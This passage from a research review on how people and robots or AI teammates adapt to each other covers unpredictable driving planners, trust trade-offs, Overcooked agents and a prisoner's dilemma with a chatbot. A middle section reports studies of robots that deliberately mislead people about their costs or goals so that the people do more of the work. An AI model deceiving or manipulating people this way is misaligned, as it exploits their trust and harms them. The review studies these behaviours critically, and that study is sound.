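Including all these models is not much of an achievement for a framework, because almost any behaviour that depends on the past can be written with enough hidden states. The framework leaves the hard part, specifying g_l, to the designer. In one simulation, the driver at first treated the robot as the leader. If the robot had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, she took the lead herself, and she went back to following after a crash. Over 100 encounters, a planner that considered both roles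 slowed her down more and had fewer collisions than one that assumed she always followed. This is unsurprising, because the first planner was given the two roles she actually switched between.

### A drone and a car that are hard to predict

For a study with a flying drone, Sagheb and colleagues simplified the framework. They took φ to be the person's estimate of the drone's reward, and gave the drone a bonus for keeping her unsure of it:

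drone's total = task reward + λ × (her uncertainty about the drone's reward one step later)

The number λ sets the size of the bonus. The informative car on the 2016 poster had the opposite kind of bonus, which rewarded it for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver.

The drone switched at random between giving way only when the person was very close and giving way when she was farther away. The comparison drone used the best-response planner and always gave way at the same distance. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower, crossing paths with each drone 25 times.

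The best-response drone spent significantly more time reversing to let people through. It also reversed more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, as expected if people had learned that it would back off, but this difference was not significant (reported one-sided p = 0.09; a two-sided test would give about 0.18). Reversing time is an imperfect measure of influence because it depends on the distance at which the drone gives way.

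The driving study is better evidence. Twenty people drove beside three versions of an autonomous car, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One version used the best-response planner, one added random noise to that planner's actions, and one used the full framework. At first, all three slowed people down or made them yield. In the example trajectories from the end of the experiment, drivers had found ways around the first two versions, but the car using the full framework still crossed the intersection ahead of them.

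Averaged over all encounters, people made less progress beside the full planner in both settings (p < 0.001). The tests treated 600 encounters as if they came from 600 different people, so the true p-values are larger, though the difference on the highway was big enough that it would probably still be significant. The tests compared averages, not trends, so the claim that influence lasted depends mostly on the plots.

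Drivers rated the full planner as harder to predict than the other two, including the noisy one. Noise in a car's steering doesn't stop people from learning whether the car will back off. The robot seems to keep its influence only while they are unsure whether it will back off.

### Trading influence against trust

People may not like sharing a road with a car they can't predict. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, a July 2026 study that shares several authors with the 2025 one, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues tried to measure and reduce the harm to trust.

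Their model of the driver also has a slow part and a fast part. The slow part, φ, is now her belief about the robot, from 0 if she is sure it will be assertive to 1 if she is sure it will yield. The fast part, z, is how much weight she puts on making progress and on avoiding a collision. A driver who expects the robot to yield puts more weight on progress. In the planner's forecasts, z moves halfway towards its new value at each one-second step. φ moves a quarter of the way towards what the robot's latest movements suggest, so it can still change a good deal within one merge.

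The robot can't see either part. It keeps 20 guesses about her belief and, for each of them, 50 guesses about her current weights, and it gives more weight to the guesses that best explain her driving. It then samples 100 possible sequences of its own actions, rejects those that risk a collision or a failed merge, and scores the rest with a mixture of two penalties:

influence penalty = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

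trust penalty = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

H measures how uncertain she is about whether the robot will yield. It is 0 when she is sure and 1 when she thinks both outcomes are equally likely. If we read φ as her probability that the robot will yield, the influence penalty is lowest when φ is about one-third. The trust penalty is lowest when she is certain that the robot will yield.

Mun and colleagues compared three controllers. A transparent one used only the trust penalty, and an unpredictable one used only the influence penalty. The third switched from transparent to unpredictable if fewer than three of its last five merges had succeeded or if the driver seemed to expect it to yield, and switched back when neither was true.

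Thirty people drove through 20 simulated merges with each controller. They got furthest along the road beside the transparent controller, and their progress increased over the 20 merges as they learned to exploit it. The switching controller held them back significantly more than the transparent one (p < 0.01), but how far it held them back did not differ significantly from the unpredictable one. Mun and colleagues describe this second result as equivalent efficacy, though their test can't establish that. The next table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

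| | Transparent | Unpredictable | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Discomfort | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People trusted the switching controller significantly more than the unpredictable one, but its median trust rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale. It restored some of the lost trust, but people felt about as tense with it as with the unpredictable controller.

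The transparent controller was also the most accommodating, because the trust penalty rewards convincing the driver that the robot will yield. People may have trusted it because they could tell what it was going to do, because it let them through, or both. The study can't separate these explanations.

Mun and colleagues tested the pure best-response planner only on simulated people, not on the 30 human drivers. They left best-response planners out of the human experiment because one with a bonus for uncertainty had done as well in simulation as their own unpredictable controller. But the pure planner has no such bonus, and simulated drivers exploited it much as they did the transparent controller. It is unknown how much real people would trust it.

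The researchers also ran the switching controller on a small electric vehicle that merged repeatedly in front of a human-driven one. The driver consistently yielded, but this demonstration mainly shows that the controller can run in real time.

### When it pays to hide the truth

If a person and a robot share payoffs, the person's best reply is also best for the robot. Correcting her beliefs then never lowers the robot's reward, provided that the correction carries no penalty and she acts on it. If their payoffs differ, her best reply may be bad for the robot, and the robot may do better when she acts on a mistaken belief.

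Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, give an example that tests this argument. A person and a robot are setting a table, and each would like the other to carry the plates. In each of two turns, only one of them can carry plates, either one or two. At the end, each gets a point for every plate on the table. Each also loses points for effort. For each turn, the robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries, and the person loses 0.25 times the square of the number they carry.

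| | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows how easily the robot carries plates | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| She trusts the robot, and it misleads her | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot brings two plates in each turn if she knows its effort penalty, but brings only one and stops if she doesn't. She assumes that it isn't trying to influence her, concludes that carrying must be hard for it, and fetches two plates herself. The robot gains 0.4 points and she loses 2. A robot whose reward was the sum of the two would do better by being honest, because the total is 6.4 when she knows the penalty and 4.8 when she doesn't.

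Losey and Sadigh also consider a person who realises that the robot may be trying to mislead her. Her suspicion helps only if she already has a fair idea of what the robot can do. If she has good reason to think carrying is easy for it, one plate isn't enough to change her mind, and the robot carries all four. If she has little idea how hard carrying is for it, the robot still misleads her.

Their second example complicates the argument. In a simulation, a person and a robot push a table towards a goal, and each tries to save effort. A robot that exploits the person's trust first pulls the table the wrong way, which convinces her to take over. Both end up better off than when the robot acts as though she already knew its objective.

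Losey and Sadigh describe the robot as misleading her, but its action at first made her estimate of its penalty for effort more accurate. She started with an estimate of about 0.1, while the true penalty averaged 5, and her estimate rose when the robot pulled the table away. An action can therefore give a false impression of the robot's goal and still correct a worse mistake about its penalty for effort. A robot can also give false evidence to a partner who shares its payoffs, as the robot that drops bottles to protect a wine glass does.

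Losey and Sadigh then had 10 people balance a simulated pendulum with a virtual robot, for five trials with each of two robot strategies. One strategy always helped. The other unbalanced the pendulum at the start so that the person would get more involved. With the second strategy, people spent more of the time controlling the pendulum, but it stayed upright for less time. Some of their extra effort may simply have gone into correcting the disturbance.

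A survey asked people whether the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright. Their average answer was 5.60 out of 7 for the helpful strategy and 3.45 for the other, though the goal was the same in both. With the second strategy, the robot misled people about its goal, yet they felt they understood it about as well as with the helpful one (5.05 and 5.45, not a significant difference).

The researchers hope to help patients in rehabilitation, who can come to rely on a robot's assistance. A robot that seems less willing may get them to do more of the exercise themselves. But the survey did not ask whether people minded being misled, and five trials are too few to show whether they would have noticed, though the driving studies suggest they might.

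### Whether robots should stay unpredictable

One argument for making a car unpredictable is that people learn to exploit one that is predictably polite. The transparent controller became less effective as drivers got used to it. A car that always gives way may also delay its passengers, who have as much right to use the road as anyone else, while others push past. Unpredictability wasn't obviously dangerous in the simulators. At Sagheb and colleagues' intersection, the car that people found hardest to predict had the fewest collisions.

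But people in a simulator can't get hurt, and drivers on real roads depend on predicting one another. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig found that a model of lane changes fits human driving data better if it accounts for how unpredictable the surrounding cars are. This suggests that people already adjust to unpredictable cars, which is why a robot can make them yield by being unpredictable. But they then have to drive more cautiously or uncomfortably around it.

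The measures of success in these studies also favour the robot. If a car is rewarded for slowing another driver down, her lost time counts as a success whether or not she was driving too fast. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) instead builds courtesy towards other drivers into the planner, and finds that courtesy helps explain how people drive. People could still exploit a courteous car, but its designers would at least have to account for the inconvenience it causes.

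A car might also be both assertive and predictable. Mun and colleagues simulated such a controller and found that simulated drivers made as much progress against it as against the transparent, yielding one. They conclude that influence depends on how predictable the car is, not on whether the driver expects it to yield. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive whenever they stayed fairly sure about the robot for six steps, even if they were sure it would not yield. The result is therefore weak evidence about real people, who may well let a car in if they are certain it is coming. The user study did not include this controller, which would have been the most useful comparison.

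Such a car must still avoid a crash, which makes its assertiveness hard to believe. One possible answer is to randomize, as the airport patrols do, since the method needn't be kept secret. In the invented merge, suppose the robot announced that it would hold its course one time in six. The driver would then average 0 by keeping going and about 0.17 by giving way, so she should give way. But the threat works only if the car would let a collision happen one time in six, which no manufacturer could defend. The drone used a safer version, varying how early it gave way but still giving way in the end.

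Secrecy would be hard to maintain in any case. A driver who meets hundreds of cars running the same software can apply what she learns from one to all the others, and she can read online what other drivers have learned. A manufacturer would need a policy that still worked after everyone knew about it.

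## How people adapt to AI teammates in computer games

Computer games can record every move a player makes, so a person's adjustments to an AI teammate should be easier to track in a game than adjustments to a robot in a kitchen. But most experiments with AI teammates test whether the AI is a good partner, and the results often include little about how the person's behavior changed.

### Score, ratings and strategy

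Much of this research uses *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to deliver dishes before time runs out. In one possible game, a person starts out making salad and the agent starts out making soup. If the agent switches to salad, the team delivers more dishes, even though the person hasn't changed what she does. If she switches to soup instead, the score may rise by just as much, so the team's score doesn't show which of them adapted.

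A player's rating of the agent doesn't show whether she adapted to it either. She might call it a good partner because it followed her, or because she had got used to it. To measure adaptation directly, researchers have to record her strategy, such as which recipe she chooses and whether she waits for the agent to start, and check whether that strategy changes as she gets to know the agent.

Few studies seem to measure how fast people and machines learn to work together. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed research from before January 2024 in which people and machines adapt to each other. Of the 77 studies in its main count, 24 measured effectiveness, 15 efficiency and 10 accuracy, but only two measured learning rates. It was often unclear what "accuracy" referred to, and one study based it on people's impressions. Samples were also small,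 averaging 32 people in studies from 2020 onwards.

The count of two studies that followed people's behaviour is probably too low. For example, Kumar and colleagues list the 2016 table-carrying experiment under effectiveness, although one of its main results was how many people switched to the robot's plan.

Some experiments try to prevent adaptation. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car at a crossing. They varied the pairings and hid each partner's identity to limit learning from repeated play. They drew principles from these games and built them into an AI player, which scored 43 per cent more with people than people had scored with each other. In another test, language models played against recordings of people, who could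 not react to them. These methods can show how well an AI fits people's existing behaviour, but not how people would change after a week with it.

### An agent trained for people who follow

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the assumption that its partner will adapt to it. Their version of Overcooked has three recipes, and each needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen. The cooks therefore fail if they settle on different recipes, and they can't talk to agree on one.

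Training two agents together from scratch is a poor way to make a teammate for people, because the agents tend to develop private signals that a person would have no way of knowing. Agents trained this way succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19 per cent of the time with others.

Nested training begins with hand-designed cooks that never change their recipe. A second group of agents trains with these cooks and learns to wait, see which recipe its partner has started, and join in. The researchers then freeze the second group and use it in place of people to train the final agent.

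The final agent learned to go first, whereas an agent trained only with unchanging cooks learns to wait. If its partner also waits, neither starts. Biswas and colleagues tested six agent designs with simulated adaptive partners that the agents had not met in training. The designs succeeded in 35 to 63 per cent of rounds after training with unchanging cooks, and 68 to 92 per cent after nested training.

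When the team got as far as plating an ingredient, the NestRL agent chose its recipe before its partner did 80 per cent of the time. When the agent chose first, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84 per cent of the time. The 84 per cent figure comes from simulated partners that had learned to follow, so it is not evidence about people.

In a harder version, each simulated partner could make only some of the recipes, and the agent didn't know which. It learned to find out by picking up an ingredient, holding it and watching its partner. The partner typically responded within 12 steps if it could use that ingredient, and after 29 if not. The agent succeeded in 77 per cent of rounds, mostly because its first guess was usually right. After a wrong guess, it switched to a suitable ingredient 61 per cent of the time, and even then the team succeeded in only 21 per cent of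 cases.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the NestRL agent with 25 people. Each person played two sets of five 40-second rounds with it and two sets with PACE, an agent trained only with unchanging partners. Teams delivered a dish in 79.6 per cent of rounds with the NestRL agent and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). Over the five rounds, the delivery rate rose with the NestRL agent but stayed flat with PACE, and the difference in trend was significant (p = 0.008).

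Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person. But the person may have been learning to follow the agent, or both may have been adjusting, as in the bar-height games. The researchers determined who led and who followed with simulated partners, but they report only delivery rates and ratings for people.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. People rated the NestRL agent 4.42 out of 7 for adapting its behaviour to coordinate with them, and PACE 2.56 (p = 0.018). But in the simulations, the NestRL agent mostly led and its partners followed. If the same happened with people, they were crediting the agent with adjustments they had made themselves.

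### An agent that expects people to change course

The TALENTS agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that its partner may switch strategy at any moment. It does not model why the partner switches or which strategy will come next.

To build TALENTS, its designers recorded many games between different agents and used a neural network to sort the players into types by their behavior. They then trained TALENTS to work with each type. During a game, TALENTS uses each type to predict the partner's next action and gives more weight to the types whose predictions are more accurate. It then plays the strategy that suits the type with the most weight.

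A simple version of this method would be slow to notice that a partner had changed type. Suppose there are two types, and each of the partner's actions is twice as likely under the correct type as under the other. After 20 actions, the odds in favour of the correct type are about a million to one. If the partner then switches, the agent needs 21 more actions before it favours the new type. TALENTS avoids this by spreading a little of the weight equally across all the types after every action. If it spread 10 per cent each time, it would favour the new type after three actions. When the researchers replaced a simulated partner with a different one halfway through a game, the version without this step failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

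In the study with people, 119 participants each played three four-minute games, one with TALENTS and one with each of two other agents. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS as a more fluent and trustworthy partner than the simpler of the other two agents. Judging by the test statistics, these analyses included only 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings, after the researchers removed inactive players and people who failed attention checks.

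This experiment is large for the field, but score and ratings can't show whether anyone changed strategy. The agent's weights track which type of cook the person most resembles after each action, so a log of them could show when a person changed strategy and whether the change followed something the agent did.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, estimated people's strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They had 234 people play seven matches each. In every round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After each round, the match had an 80 per cent chance of continuing, so its expected length was five rounds.

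Three groups knowingly played against a chatbot running the language model GPT-5.2. One group could not chat with it, one chatted before each match, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person instead before every round.

People cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds when they couldn't chat with it, 84 per cent when they had a single conversation before each match, and 85 per cent when they chatted every round. People who chatted every round with a human partner cooperated in 76 per cent of rounds. The difference between human and AI partners was just short of significance (p = 0.051), and it shrank to 3 points in the last three matches.

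The result here also depends on the measure. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated was 14 points higher with the AI than with a human partner, but people's own cooperation was only 8 points higher. Part of the 14-point gap came from the AI, which rarely defected first.

Anwar and Georgalos estimated the mixture of six rules that best explained people's choices, allowing for occasional errors. Two rules are to always defect and to always cooperate. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a choice that turned out well and changes one that didn't. The last rule punishes a defection for two rounds. The next table gives the estimated share of people who followed each rule.

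| Person's rule | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each match | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

When players chatted every round, tit-for-tat was the most common rule against a human partner, but nobody used it against the AI (p = 0.001). Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. This conclusion is too strong, because the rise in unconditional cooperation from 15 per cent with a human to 40 per cent with the AI narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062), and 54 per cent of people playing the AI still seem to have followed a conditional rule.

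The estimates are also less certain than the table suggests. Under every rule except constant defection, a player cooperates until somebody defects, so only the rounds after a defection can distinguish the rules. When people played with the AI and had a chat every round, these rounds made up 16 per cent of the total. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first 95 per cent of the time. The estimates therefore depend largely on how people behaved after the AI had responded to their defection.

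The two groups differed in more than the type of partner. The people who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, and those with human partners were in Birmingham. Chats with the AI could last up to two minutes, to allow for its slower replies, while chats between people could last up to 40 seconds.

### Whether cooperating was the best reply

In every group, the AI cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of matches, and its later play looked most like tit-for-tat. The next table shows a person's expected total points per match under three simple plans, depending on the AI's rule.

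| Person's plan | AI plays tit-for-tat | AI plays grim trigger | AI always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every round | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 133 | 37 | 157 |
| Defect every round | 105 | 105 | 185 |

Constant cooperation is the best of the three strategies against an AI that punishes defection, and the worst against one that never does. For a person who doesn't know which kind she faces, it is better than constant defection unless she thinks the AI is more than 56 per cent likely never to punish. When there was a chat every round, an estimated 23 per cent of AI partners always cooperated.

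Players in this group who had threatened to punish a defection did so only half the time when the other player defected. This result mostly describes the AI, although Anwar and Georgalos present it as a finding about people. By their counts, the AI made about 545 threats in this group and people made only about 14. Cooperating is still the better reply even if the AI punishes only half of all defections, and for one round, because a single defection gains 7 points and then loses an average of 12.

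This explains why people should cooperate with the AI, but not why they should prefer unconditional cooperation to tit-for-tat. If neither player ever defects, a person earns the same with either rule. But suppose a person playing tit-for-tat against a tit-for-tat AI defects by mistake. The AI copies her defection in the next round, she copies the AI's in the round after, and they take turns defecting until the match ends. She can expect 82 points from the rounds after her mistake, compared with 120 if she accepts one round of punishment and keeps cooperating.

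For someone who sometimes slips, unconditional cooperation is therefore a better reply than tit-for-tat to an AI that plays tit-for-tat. It would be a bad reply to an AI that played grim trigger, because after one slip the person would earn nothing for the rest of the match. People may have sensed that the AI would cooperate again after a slip, especially when they could talk to it every round. But Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants how they expected the AI to play, so we can't tell whether people acted on a belief about it or just didn't want to retaliate against a chatbot.

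### People who never found out

The group that couldn't chat is the clearest case of people failing to adapt well. An estimated 40 per cent of them defected in every round, although the AI almost always opened with cooperation and its play fitted tit-for-tat in 90 per cent of cases. These players could expect 105 points a match instead of 150, or £8.40 instead of £12 at the experiment's exchange rate.

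These people may have misunderstood the AI. Someone who always defects sees it cooperate once and then defect for most of the match. She could easily conclude that it is hostile after the first round. That belief fits everything she has observed, but she never sees how the AI would have responded if she had cooperated. Similarly, a driver who always gives way never learns that the robot car would have stopped.

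They may also have understood the AI and tried to take advantage of it. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier one-shot games in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a human would, yet exploited it more. Trying to exploit a tit-for-tat player is a mistake in a repeated game, but someone who thinks only about the current round will do it. The experiment also had no group that played other people without chatting, so it doesn't show that people defect more against an AI.

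Some people did adjust. Both sides cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in the first three matches and 52 per cent in the last three. The researchers reset the AI before every match, so this increase must have come from what people had learned, apart from any effect of the later matches being shorter. But many people still defected after repeatedly seeing the AI open with cooperation.

### Learning a reply or copying a plan

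In Overcooked, the best response to an agent that has started making a salad is to help make it, and a person who copies the agent's plan would do the same. The results with the NestRL agent and TALENTS therefore couldn't distinguish best response from plan-copying, even if the researchers had recorded every recipe that people chose. Such a record would still show how quickly people switched to the agent's recipe, and whether some never did.

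The effect of chatting in the prisoner's dilemma fits plan-copying quite well, though a best-response model that allowed for speech would also predict it. People cooperated in the first round of a match 58 per cent of the time without a chat and 92 per cent of the time after one, before the AI had made a move in that match. They seem to have agreed to a joint plan and carried it out. But the AI also threatened to punish defection in about 96 per cent of these conversations, so anyone who believed the threat could have worked out that cooperating was in their interest.

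People do not seem to have copied the AI's rule, at least when they chatted every round. The AI's play looked most like tit-for-tat, so copying it would have made tit-for-tat more common among its partners, but the estimated share of partners who played tit-for-tat was zero. This is only weak evidence because so few rounds were informative.

None of these games tests the main claim of partial adaptation, that learning about one of a partner's actions doesn't teach a person about the others. The constant defectors fit the broader idea that people learn only about what they have seen, but they never saw the result of cooperating, which was their own action and not their partner's. A test of the claim would need an agent with at least two actions that people misjudge for unrelated reasons, like the robot that knocked over a bin and couldn't lift a full bottle.

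Overcooked would suit an experiment on whether people copy an AI teammate's plan or learn the best response to it. Suppose an agent can carry onions but can't reach the plates, and its soup burns unless someone else turns off the stove. A player who copied its plan would fetch onions too, while one who had learned the best response would bring the plates. If she had seen only that the agent couldn't reach the plates, what she did the first time it put a pot on the stove would show how far she had generalized from that.
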